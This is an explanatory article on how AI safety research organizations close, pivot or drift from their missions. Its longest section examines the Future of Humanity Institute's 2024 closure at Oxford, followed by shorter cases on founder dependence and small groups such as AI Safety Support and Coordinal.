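# Closures, pivots and mission drift in AI safety research organizations

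## What closure, pivot and mission drift mean

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or a system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Technical researchers study how trained models work internally, test them for dangerous abilities and develop training methods that make them more reliable. Others work on policy, including standards, law, international agreements and forecasts of where the technology is heading. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people do technical work and 500 do policy work. These figures are intuitive guesses made after a review of team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One commenter noted that each revision had raised the earlier figures and suggested that the true number could be 1.5 or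 2 times as large.

More than half of the technical organizations on the list have five staff or fewer, and the largest, the British government's AI Security Institute, has about 50. Only three of the seventy technical organizations are listed as having closed, all in 2024. They are the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, a research group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last also appears on the list of non-technical organizations, as an advocacy group founded in 2024. The field therefore lost either two or three organizations that year, depending on whether a group that drops its old work for new work has closed or pivoted.

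### Who employs, who pays, who decides

Nearly all of this work happens in one of four organizational forms, meaning the legal and institutional type of the body that does it.

| Form | Who employs the staff | Who holds the money | Who can change the task | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University institute | The university | The university, in accounts it keeps for the institute | The director, within what the department allows on posts and fundraising | The university |
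| Independent nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit | Its board, usually on the chief executive's proposal | Its board; in practice also its funders, by not renewing |
| Company, or a team inside one | The company | The company | Management | Management, for a team; the owners, for the whole company |
| Government institute | A ministry or agency | The ministry or agency, out of the state budget | Ministers and senior officials | The government, or a legislature that stops the funds |

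The table leaves out some variation. For instance, a university cannot easily shut a tenured professor's research group, but the group usually ends when the professor leaves.

An independent nonprofit has no owners. Its board has legal control. The board is a small group of directors (trustees, in a British charity) who hire and dismiss the chief executive, are responsible for the organization's finances and can vote to dissolve it. No outsider can order the organization to change course, but a funder who provides all its money may be able to bring about a change without that authority.

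Many young research groups look like the second row of the table but are legally closer to the first, because they work under fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives donations for a project that has no charitable status. Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, sponsored seven projects in 2023, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. *Fiscal Sponsorships for AI Safety Research* describes a similar service from Convergence Analysis, which holds the funds, provides the contracts, files the returns and checks that the money goes to a charitable purpose.

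The project's independence depends on its agreement with the sponsor. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the two most common models. Under the comprehensive model, the project becomes a program of the sponsor, which employs the staff, owns the assets, carries the liabilities and generally takes 10 to 15 percent of donations. The sponsor's board can change the project as it sees fit, and the project's money is at risk if the sponsor gets into financial trouble. Under the pre-approved grant model, the project remains a separate organization that runs its own affairs, and the sponsor passes donations on to it as grants, typically for a fee of 4 to 9 percent.

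A comprehensive sponsor, like a university, is a host in the sense that it is a larger institution that employs a smaller one's staff and holds its money. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, in *Guidelines for Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship*, describes the sponsor's board as the "ultimate governing body" of every project it sponsors. When a project leaves, the network expects the sponsor to consult the original donors where appropriate and either pass the remaining assets to a successor charity or settle their use in another way that fits their original purpose. Leaving can still be complicated, and Northeastern University School of Law advises projects to agree on exit terms at the start.

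### Grants, reserves and runway

Nonprofits and university institutes get most of their money from grants. Recipients can spend a restricted grant only on the purpose the donor names, such as a two-year study of how to detect deception in language models. They can spend an unrestricted grant on anything that serves their mission, including rent, salaries between projects, or a change of direction. An organization can therefore have plenty of money in the bank but be unable to use any of it for general expenses such as accounting.

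Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on its reserves at its current rate of spending. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, defines reserves in *Charity reserves* as the part of a charity's unrestricted funds that it can freely spend. This excludes restricted grants, the buildings and equipment a charity uses, money it has set aside for essential future spending, and commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities in its accounts. In the sample for the Commission's *Charity reserves policies*, fewer than a quarter of charities stated the correct figure for their reserves, and many trustees seemed to think that all unrestricted funds were reserves.

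Take an invented nonprofit with £2.4 million in funds that spends £150,000 a month. Dividing one by the other gives sixteen months. But £1.2 million of the total is a restricted grant for a single project, and another £300,000 sits in computing equipment and a contract the director has already signed:

(£2,400,000 − £1,200,000 − £300,000) ÷ £150,000 = 6 months

If the restricted grant covers £50,000 a month of the project's own costs, the reserves have to cover only the other £100,000, and the runway lengthens to nine months. But closing also costs money. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Leading at the End*, the consultant John MacIntosh recommends three to six months of operating funds for a really good closure. On that advice, the board has three to six months to find new money or start winding down, rather than the sixteen suggested by the bank balance.

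The Charity Commission does not set a correct level of reserves, and accepts that many new charities have had no chance to build any. It also notes that some funders' terms forbid recipients to put money aside. A young research group funded by restricted grants can face both constraints.

### The terms, and a test

Closure is the end of an organization as a working body, whether its own people chose to end it or somebody else did. An organization can close in this sense while still existing legally. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, interviewed the leaders of eight small mental health nonprofits in New York State, four of which looked dead in the official filings. Of those four, one had plainly closed and another was still operating. A third was what Searing calls a zombie, an organization that has never formally disbanded but no longer attempts to pursue its mission. Most of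 the people in the fourth had dissolved it and formed a new organization with a similar purpose, which Searing calls reincarnation. Under the definition above, the zombie has closed, and so has the fourth organization, even though its people carried on in the new one. Eight organizations are too few to estimate rates, but they show that filings alone can mislead.

A spin-out is a team that leaves its parent organization and becomes a separate one. The parent usually survives, unlike in a reincarnation. A typical example is a sponsored project that becomes an independent charity.

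The remaining three terms describe organizations that continue to operate. A pivot is a deliberate, announced change in an organization's main line of work that it says serves the same mission. An imposed redirection is a change of task ordered by the body that owns or controls the organization. Mission drift is a gradual change in an organization's goals that it has not announced or does not acknowledge.

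An organization pivots when its own leaders decide to pursue the same mission by a different method and announce the change. If a ministry, a parent company or a sponsor's board orders the change, it is an imposed redirection, even if the director later presents it favorably. An organization has drifted if it now works towards a different goal and never announced the change. An unannounced change of method alone is none of these, since researchers often change techniques.

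An organization that openly adopts a different mission has neither pivoted nor drifted. It is more accurately described as a new organization that has taken over the old one's name and staff.

Announcing a new mission after an organization has drifted doesn't turn the drift into a pivot, though the announcement may be sincere. Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019), in *Anchors Aweigh*, use the term "mission work" for efforts to bring an organization's image and its actions back into line. They discuss Facebook, whose leaders gave the company a new mission statement after years of criticism over its use of personal data.

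Scholars disagree about how much of this counts as "drift". Grimes and colleagues define mission drift as a break that outsiders perceive between what an organization does and what they took it to be. On this definition, drift can be planned and can even help an organization adapt. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, object that this blurs the line between drift and ordinary strategic change. They note that earlier work had treated drift as slow, unintentional and often visible only in retrospect. *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025) has the narrowest definition, which includes only changes that members did not intend, notice or want. That definition is hard to apply from outside, because an observer can check whether leaders announced a change but can seldom check whether the leaders noticed it. The definition used in the test therefore includes cases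 where leaders know about a change and keep quiet.

Organizations may have reason to keep quiet about a change of mission. Grimes and colleagues argue that audiences forgive a coordinated, publicly explained change more readily because it looks deliberate rather than careless. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues expect the opposite for organizations with a single mission, because an open departure is easy to see and draws punishment, while people overlook or forgive an accidental one. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests its claim on research organizations. If Varendh-Mansson and colleagues are right, open pivots will draw more punishment than silent drift, and the public record will contain too few examples of drift.

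### Two hard cases

A hypothetical institute has a charter that requires it to take up a new topic every five years. It has worked on AI safety, and in the fifth year its board announces a move to engineered pandemics. This is a pivot because the board chose and announced the change while the mission (say, to open up neglected problems and hand them on to others) stayed the same. The pivot is routine. No funder withdrew and the charter set the date in advance, so it would be a mistake to count it as a symptom of trouble.

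The result is odder if the board does nothing. Suppose the fifth year passes, the staff have built careers in AI safety, the funders like the work, and the institute carries on without comment. An outsider would see no change, but this is mission drift, because the institute has stopped working towards what its charter lays down and has not admitted it. Other AI safety researchers would probably welcome the drift, though they would regret the pivot. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues similarly observe that when an organization houses several missions in separate units, one audience can see a shift as faithful to the mission while another sees it as a betrayal.

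In the second case, it is harder to tell whether the organization has drifted. A nonprofit tests AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes what it finds. At first, foundations pay for nearly all of its work. Four years later, one AI company pays for 70 percent of it as a client. The nonprofit has kept its name and mission statement, and it never announced the change or held a meeting to decide on it.

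Funder concentration, the degree to which an organization's income comes from few sources, creates a risk of mission drift but does not show that drift has occurred. Nor does reliance on a client amount to an imposed redirection, unless a contract or board seat gives the client control of the organization. Whether a nonprofit that tests AI models has drifted depends on its work, including whether it still tests models from companies other than its client, whether it still publishes results the client dislikes, and which studies it planned in the first year but never ran. If it does less of the work that the client dislikes while its mission statement still promises that work, it has drifted, even if each contract was reasonable.

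Grimes and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for mission drift. They argue that when leaders have little discretionary money, members' attention shifts towards whoever controls the largest share of the organization's potential resources, and the core of the work shifts with it. They argue that leaders with a great deal of discretionary money also drift, because they fund pet projects. On their account, the steadiest organizations are those whose resources roughly match their needs.

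A defender of the nonprofit could reasonably reply that testing a company's models before release may be the most useful thing a safety group can do, and that the client's money pays for more of it. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a nanotechnology start-up that puts more effort into science. Observers could disagree about whether it is abandoning its commercial aim or investing in it. When two goals are this closely linked, the evidence may not settle the question, and the case should then be labeled "possible drift".

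### Closure without failure

None of these terms implies that an organization succeeded or failed. *Considering Closure*, from the National Council of Nonprofits, gives five reasons for an organization to close: running out of money, completing its mission, losing a leader who held it together, losing relevance, and having a structure at odds with its values. The collective 13P closed because it had completed its mission. Thirteen playwrights founded it to produce one play by each member, and after the thirteenth play they published an anthology and shut it down. Two of the nonprofits Searing studied had aimed at one particular law or regulation, and when it failed or changed, they disappeared or re-formed around something else.

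An organization can also close while it still has money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* describes Full Frame, whose leaders chose to close it and arranged for its website to stay up for at least eight more years, with more free research on it than before. Benefits Data Trust, an American charity that helped people claim public benefits, by contrast closed after its finances failed, despite a $20 million unrestricted gift in 2022. According to the National Council of Nonprofits, it announced its closure in June 2024 and had let all 300 employees go two months later. Its services were still working, and a year before the announcement it had helped 120,000 people obtain $182 million in benefits.

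## Dependence on a host: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects, especially how humanity might destroy itself. It opened in 2005 with money for three years and closed on 16 April 2024, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. Oxford employed its staff and held its money, and the Faculty of Philosophy administered both.

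Most of what outsiders know about the institute's closure comes from people who worked there. Sandberg, who joined in January 2006 and stayed until the end, wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), and warns readers that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough later interviewed former staff for a magazine article and a book. According to his *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the faculty's chair declined to comment, and the university answered a detailed set of questions with a three-sentence statement. The faculty's side of the dispute is therefore almost entirely missing.

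### From three researchers to forty staff

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow, founded the institute. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of the gift paid for Bostrom and a few colleagues. According to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom hired three researchers and looked for people who could work on questions with no settled method.

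In its first years the institute mostly studied the ethics of using technology to enhance human abilities, partly on a European Union grant. Money was short. Sandberg recalls that members felt they had to write papers other academics would recognize, and sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which limited whom it could hire.

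The institute pivoted to artificial intelligence around 2010, on its own judgement. Bostrom was writing a book on existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Sandberg describes this as the institute's usual method of taking up a neglected topic, showing that progress is possible, drawing others in, and then moving on to something new.

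After *Superintelligence* came out, the institute grew quickly. It added a program on AI governance (how governments and companies should manage the technology), a biosecurity team, doctoral scholarships, and a scheme that gave young researchers two years to find their own research questions. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Several members gave evidence to the British parliament, and Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee. Two former researchers, Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method every major developer adopted for training language models on people's judgements of their answers.

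### Where the money came from

Sandberg lists the main sources of income:

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Martin, through Oxford's Martin School | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Martin School, program on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| One private donor, for the same program | 2012–2014 | £225,000 |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 |
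| Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to the institute's researchers | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

Sandberg puts the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 at 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. The sums in the table give roughly those shares without the Future of Life Institute's grants, so his figures seem to cover core funding rather than every research grant. By that count, the institute received somewhat more than £4 million in its first eleven years, about a third of the 2018 grant.

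Amlin, a reinsurer (an insurer of insurance companies), funded the institute to find out how serious one risk to its industry was. Much of the industry relies on the same few computer models to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes. If a shared model is wrong, many firms will be wrong at once, much as banks were in the crisis of 2007–8. The institute studied the biases and social habits that lead insurers to trust the same models, and in 2015 it produced a scoring system for the risk. Sandberg thinks the work was useful but "not a natural fit", and the institute later handed it over to another Oxford research group.

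The insurance work never displaced the institute's main agenda, and it ended once the institute had other money. It could still look like the start of mission drift, since a paying client was steering part of the research, and it did take time and focus. Sandberg quotes an earlier complaint from inside the institute that it had to chase academic grants for less important work because it lacked unrestricted funds, and that donors might then hold this work against it.

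Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety research, gave the institute unrestricted money, and researchers could set up subgroups with wide autonomy. The gift behind the 2018 grant was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Sandberg reports that much of it went unspent because the faculty could process only a limited number of new hires and later froze hiring.

The institute needed the faculty's cooperation to spend money on staff, which was nearly all it wanted to spend money on. A runway calculation would have left out this dependence and suggested that the institute was safe.

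### How a faculty can stop a funded institute

Because the university employs an institute's staff and keeps its accounts, it can halt the institute's work in several ways without formally deciding to close it.

The institute's dependence on Oxford mattered most in hiring. Oxford's pay scales and appointment rules applied to every post, however rich the institute's donors were. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to make senior appointments from other disciplines through a philosophy faculty. Candidates without a conventional academic background were also very hard to appoint, which sometimes blocked people from under-represented groups. These were serious limits for an institute that wanted computer scientists, economists and biologists, even before any hiring freeze.

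The host also has to accept and release grants. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into the institute's account within the faculty. A more serious problem arose during the pandemic, after Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, had led a successful project to forecast the spread of COVID-19. A philanthropist offered money to extend the forecasts to the whole world before the second wave, but the expansion never happened. Ough reports that accepting the grant was too difficult administratively, partly because the project needed to hire outside software engineers.

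Sandberg explains that dismissing staff is practically impossible at Oxford, so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended perhaps 30 percent of them. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual people, but the institute had to recruit constantly to stay the same size.

Take a simplified version, with 40 people on three-year contracts that end at different times. The institute extends 30 percent of contracts as usual, but it cannot hire anyone new. After three years, every original contract has come up for renewal once:

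40 × 0.30 = 12

In this example, twenty-eight people have left without being dismissed. The real institute did not follow this path exactly, since some staff left before their contracts ended and the freeze was occasionally lifted by negotiation. But its headcount also shrank, and by June 2022, according to Ough, it had fallen back to its 2017 level.

### Two freezes in 2020

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute says that the Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Ough says that the university imposed the freeze in late 2020 and that it shocked the staff. One forum commenter has offered a more innocent explanation, that all of Oxford stopped hiring when the pandemic struck and the institute's freeze was part of general cost-cutting.

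Oxford did impose a general hiring freeze. BBC News' *Coronavirus* reported that the vice-chancellor, Louise Richardson, announced it in an email to staff as a response to financial uncertainty, for an initial 12 months. The University of Oxford (2020) rules, which took effect on 21 April 2020, suspended recruitment to internally funded posts unless a candidate already had an offer or the post met special criteria. They did not apply to posts in grades 1 to 10 that external grants paid for in full. The University of Oxford's *Recruitment Protocol Glossary* describes the purpose as managing the number and salary costs of university-funded staff.

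Philanthropists paid for most of the institute's work, so these rules should not have affected most of its hiring. The exemption might not have covered every post, since its wording refers to external grants and Oxford may have classed some donations differently. But other evidence also suggests that the institute's freeze was a separate measure. It covered fundraising as well as recruitment, started months after the general freeze, and was still in force in 2022. A researcher who joined the institute in October 2021, on an offer made in late 2020, has disputed the commenter's explanation. The researcher says the scheme for young researchers could not recruit a new group in January 2021, while another institute in the same faculty kept hiring.

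The staff had also anticipated this. In 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, they held a brainstorming session on threats to the institute's existence, using a shared document where people could vote on each other's suggestions. One participant told Ough that many of the entries were some version of "administrative headwinds", and that some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze.

A university-wide freeze on internally funded posts began in April 2020, and a separate freeze on the institute began in late 2020. The pandemic may still have contributed to the second freeze. Oxford asked departments to check that grants were not adding costs to their own budgets, and a faculty that already found the institute burdensome might then have examined it more closely. No public document shows that this happened.

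### The governance team leaves, the others stay

Allan Dafoe founded the institute's Governance of AI Program in 2017, and it grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions and went on to great success.

The governance team's spin-out is the nearest thing to an experiment here. The team and the rest of the institute had the same culture and overlapping interests, and they faced the same freeze at the same time. The team left the host and survived, while the institute stayed and closed within three years. The comparison is imperfect because the team was already large, had its own leader and worked on a subject that governments and companies increasingly wanted advice about. Its departure also left the institute without its biggest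 team when it could not replace anyone.

Ough writes that senior staff discussed whether the rest of the institute should leave the university, join one of Oxford's colleges, move to the Faculty of Physics, or keep Bostrom as head of research under a separate chief executive. Staff did not want to give up their connection with Oxford. Talks with the physicists failed, and staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged the talks, though Ough offers no evidence for this.

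Their reluctance is easier to understand given what Oxford had provided. In 2005 almost nobody was paying for research on human extinction, and an Oxford affiliation made the subject respectable. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom wrote about the university's "magisterial inefficiency", which had left hiding places where odd projects could grow. Leaving would also have put the unspent grant in question. A director who resigns cannot take the university's accounts along, so the institute would have had to persuade Oxford or the funder to release the money.

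Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were multiplying. At that point the institute had about 40 staff and a recent grant of £13.3 million. By the time the alternatives looked attractive, it had lost many of the people who might have made them work.

### From decline to closure

The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the approach was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scheme for young researchers, resigned. His resignation letter, which criticized Bostrom's management, reached the faculty. By then the institute had moved to Trajan House, a building on the edge of Oxford that it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as possible.

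Tanya Singh, who ran much of the institute's administration, worked up to 22 hours a day before she left in June 2022. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator who worked a fraction of her hours. The institute held seminars less often, and in the same year it lost the ability to update its website.

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur in describing how others would hear the claim. A critic had found the email, and Bostrom expected it to be made public. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but he also wrote that whether genetics plays a role in differences between groups was outside his expertise. Critics took this as a failure to reject the idea.

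Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated, and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any work for the institute. Staff wanted to know their own position, but the university would not discuss it with them because the institute's affairs were a matter for its director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his duties.

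In late 2023, the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned that the institute was closing only in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him and said he would have to give back his computer. The institute closed on 16 April.

The institute was still working when Oxford closed it, although it had stopped growing and could no longer replace the people it lost. Hammond described the final years to Ough as a slow death, and one could argue that the institute had effectively closed earlier. But in 2023 its researchers were still publishing, including an influential paper on how to assess whether AI systems might be conscious, and the institute helped organize a workshop on simulating whole brains in software.

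### Why Oxford closed it

The institute's own explanation is bureaucracy. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation", in which rigid rules and slow decisions wore down an organization built to move quickly. Bostrom, caricaturing the faculty's outlook to Ough, described a scholar of ancient philosophy retiring after forty years and the faculty hiring another one. Niel Bowerman, assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued ideas that could improve the world. Several staff members said that relations worsened after a new chair took over the faculty in 2018.

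Every former staff member Ough interviewed for the magazine article believed that the faculty had designed the freeze and related measures to throttle the institute. They may be right, but the other side's motives in a dispute are hard to establish. The grant that took 308 emails and the lost forecasting project are better evidence, but they show slow administration, which overwork could explain without hostility.

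Other insiders put much of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior administrator there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough reports that staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, travelled without completing risk assessments, and never cancelled a SIM card bought for a visitor, which left the faculty paying the monthly bill. Each problem was trivial, but the faculty's administrators had to deal with all of them.

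Ó hÉigeartaigh has also described how a small effort could improve matters. When he arrived in 2011, colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything. He began meeting the administrator once a month and found that nearly everything the institute wanted was possible if staff followed the procedure or told the right person in advance. The administrator later worked overtime to help the institute meet its deadlines.

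Cotton-Barratt's letter made a similar complaint about the later years. Ough, who has read it, calls its tone gentle and conciliatory. The letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant, but told Ough that its spread "set us back administratively by about a year". Sandberg partly agrees with the criticism, writing in a section on the institute's failures that it invested too little in university politics, sometimes misjudged how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

 

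These criticisms deserve considerable weight because they come from people who admired the institute and had little to gain by faulting it. They explain the bad relations better than they explain why the faculty chose closure over a milder remedy. Bostrom's defenders reply that his stubbornness kept the research independent, and that a more accommodating director would have produced a more ordinary institute. Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees about the research, but argues that the institute could have followed the administrative rules with almost no harm to its ideas and saved its stubbornness for the disputes that mattered.

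Scandal is another possible cause of the closure. Elon Musk had been a donor, which one newspaper headline about the closure emphasised. In the summer of 2022, staff travelled repeatedly to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to work like theirs. His companies collapsed that autumn, and the fraud embarrassed people he had supported or courted. Bostrom's email came to light about two months later.

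Scandal did not start the trouble, because the freeze began about two years before either event. The researcher who joined in October 2021 also recalls that the faculty formally reviewed the institute in early 2022. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email influenced the decision to close, and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted this. Still, the faculty made its decision within months of the investigation, and the affair is unlikely to have helped the institute find another department to take it in.

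Oxford has said very little in public about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and, after doing so, had decided to close the institute. The spokesperson acknowledged the institute's contribution and predicted that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would continue the work. According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage the institute.

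Limited administrative capacity is a more credible reason than it may sound. The institute had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Sandberg, who has no wish to excuse the faculty, also names limited capacity as one cause of the unspent grant, so it is the one explanation that both sides have offered. But the institute had millions of pounds and could have paid for more administrators. The shortage became permanent because the faculty controlled hiring and did not let the institute hire them.

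Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with new staff and a stated interest in big-picture thinking about AI. This also counts against a shortage of capacity being the only reason for the closure. Ough assumes that the lab was a replacement. Its size is unclear, and a small lab may need far less administration than an institute of 40. But the faculty evidently had room for some work on the future of AI and preferred not to do it with the institute's staff.

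The most likely explanation combines these causes. The institute ignored minor rules and outgrew the small faculty that hosted it, each side came to expect the worst of the other, and by the end of 2020 the faculty had stopped the hiring the institute depended on. The scandals came later and made the institute harder to save. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had been there since the early years, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that its closure had been "overdetermined" and reminded them that it had far outlived its original three years.

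### The Global Priorities Institute

Former staff often compare their institute's fate with that of the Global Priorities Institute, which Oxford founded in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. The two institutes belonged to the same faculty, had offices in the same building and shared some funders. According to the researcher who joined the Future of Humanity Institute in 2021, the Global Priorities Institute kept recruiting throughout the freeze. This suggests that the faculty's bureaucracy alone was not enough to stop an unusual institute.

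Ough calls the Global Priorities Institute less zany and "more academically legible" than the Future of Humanity Institute, differences that a philosophy faculty would notice. The publications in the institute's *History of GPI* support this description. They include many papers in leading philosophy and economics journals, on subjects such as population ethics, decision theory and economic growth. The Global Priorities Institute also held 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures, and prepared young economists for doctoral programs at universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

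The Global Priorities Institute also survived a change of director. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt describes taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed her, while returning to Toronto in the fall to teach. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling £2,395,000 for the institute's operating costs, which went through Oxford and through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university. A second channel of this kind lets an institute pay for some things that its host is slow to handle, though the host still controls university posts.

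The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute supports Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt. The same faculty accepted that institute, which shared many of the Future of Humanity Institute's concerns, so the older institute's conduct must have mattered. The comparison does not show how much. The Global Priorities Institute was less ambitious and closer to what philosophers and economists already did, so some of the goodwill toward it may have come from its subject matter rather than its conduct.

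The Global Priorities Institute then closed as well, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Ough's book, published that year, still cites it as the institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. The institute's history page gives the closing date but no reason, and Oxford appears to have published no explanation either. The page describes the institute's research, the research agendas remain online, and readers can sign up for news of any future project that continues the mission.

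Possible causes of the Global Priorities Institute's closure include a loss of funding, difficulty finding another director, a decision by the faculty, and a judgement by the staff that the institute had done its work. No public evidence favors one of these over the others, so the closure cannot be counted as a second case of a host ending an institute. The earlier comparison still holds, because the Global Priorities Institute could still hire in the years when the Future of Humanity Institute could not. But the closure does weaken the idea that good relations with a host are enough to make an institute last, since the Global Priorities Institute was by all accounts on better terms with Oxford and lasted less than half as long.

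## Dependence on founders

Founder dependence means that an organization's direction, funding or reputation would not survive its founder's departure. The Future of Humanity Institute's founder, Nick Bostrom, was its only director, and when Oxford suspended him in 2023, his staff had nobody else who could deal with the university for them. The Global Priorities Institute, by contrast, replaced its first director and continued. Most AI safety groups are much smaller than the Future of Humanity Institute was and have fewer people who could step in.

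### What a founder supplies

Founders can provide research direction, access to funders, reputation and daily management. An organization that loses all four at once will probably close, but if it loses only one, the kind of damage depends on which one.

Daily management covers payroll, contracts, hiring and reports to funders. If nobody does it, staff notice within weeks. But it is the easiest of a founder's roles to fill, since many people can do it and a board can advertise the job.

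When a founder leaves, the loss of their access to funders takes longer to show. Funders of a young research group have little published work to judge, so they mostly judge the founder. A successor can take over the founder's contacts but has to earn the same trust, usually by the next renewal. Until then, the organization's runway looks as long as before.

After a founder leaves, an organization can lack research direction for a long time before outsiders notice, because staff continue the projects the founder chose and keep publishing papers. The trouble starts when those projects end and someone has to choose new ones.

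A founder's reputation brings in recruits, invitations and the attention of officials. If the founder leaves on good terms, the organization keeps some of that reputation. The reputation can also harm the organization while the founder is still there, as it did when Bostrom's old email came to light.

Small groups tend to rely on one person for research direction, fundraising and reporting to funders because they have nobody to spare. A group of four that assigns one person to fundraising loses a quarter of its researchers. Funders also want to hear about the research idea from the founder who had it, and the founder then answers to them for how the group spends the money.

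Even a well-known founder can end up with administrative work. Paul Christiano, a former Future of Humanity Institute researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In *Returning to ARC*, published in August 2026, he advertised for a chief of staff to take on tasks that would otherwise fall to him, including communication, funding and project management.

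### AI Safety Support

AI Safety Support helped newcomers get into the field. It ran a newsletter and an online discussion group, offered free health coaching, acted as a fiscal sponsor, and gave beginners someone friendly to talk to. It ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to projects on long-term risks to humanity. The founder announced an indefinite pause after a period without activity.

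The founder blamed both burnout and lack of money, and said that offers of funding would not help at that point. Even with a full budget, the founder did not want to be in charge the next time the organization had to raise money. Another commenter blamed the closure entirely on funding, and pointed out that unpaid people tend to quit and move on, which makes it hard to start again. The two explanations are compatible, since the lack of money stopped the work and probably also wore out the person best placed to restart it.

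The organization might have survived if its founder had known sooner why the fund was delaying. A few days after the announcement, the founder learned that the fund had delayed because it was short of money. The fund would already have rejected an application below its usual standard. A few weeks earlier, a donor who could have funded a whole year had hesitated, taking the fund's silence as a sign of some hidden concern, and the founder did not yet know enough to correct this.

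Parts of the organization survived. The Australian charity of the same name kept sponsoring other projects, the discussion group stayed open while the founder looked for someone to take it over, and a grassroots group, AI Safety Quest, took on some of the other duties. This still counts as a closure because the body that did the organization's work had stopped operating.

Some users had made plans around it. One was considering a move to Britain and had discussed with AI Safety Support whether it might be able to sponsor work visas there within a year or two.

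### Coordinal

Coordinal Research set out to automate AI safety experiments. A researcher would type a request, such as repeating a published experiment with one change, and the system would write the code, run it and return a report. The founder quit a machine learning job in late 2024 to work on this, and published a postmortem in 2026.

Coordinal was a company, although it sought funding from many of the same sources as the field's nonprofits. After months of uncertainty about the legal form, the founder set up a Delaware corporation in one day and owned it equally with a cofounder. An investor put in $125,000 through a simple agreement for future equity, which entitles the investor to shares when the company later raises more money. Such agreements normally carry no voting rights, so no outside owner could have installed a new chief executive.

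The two founders divided the work as well as the shares, with one as chief executive and the other as head of technology. They parted in October 2025. The head of technology carried on, started working with a new cofounder in November, and parted from that cofounder in late January 2026. The remaining founder chose not to explain either split in public, and shared the postmortem with both former partners before publishing it. Settling the splits, including agreements on intellectual property and fair pay, took time and money.

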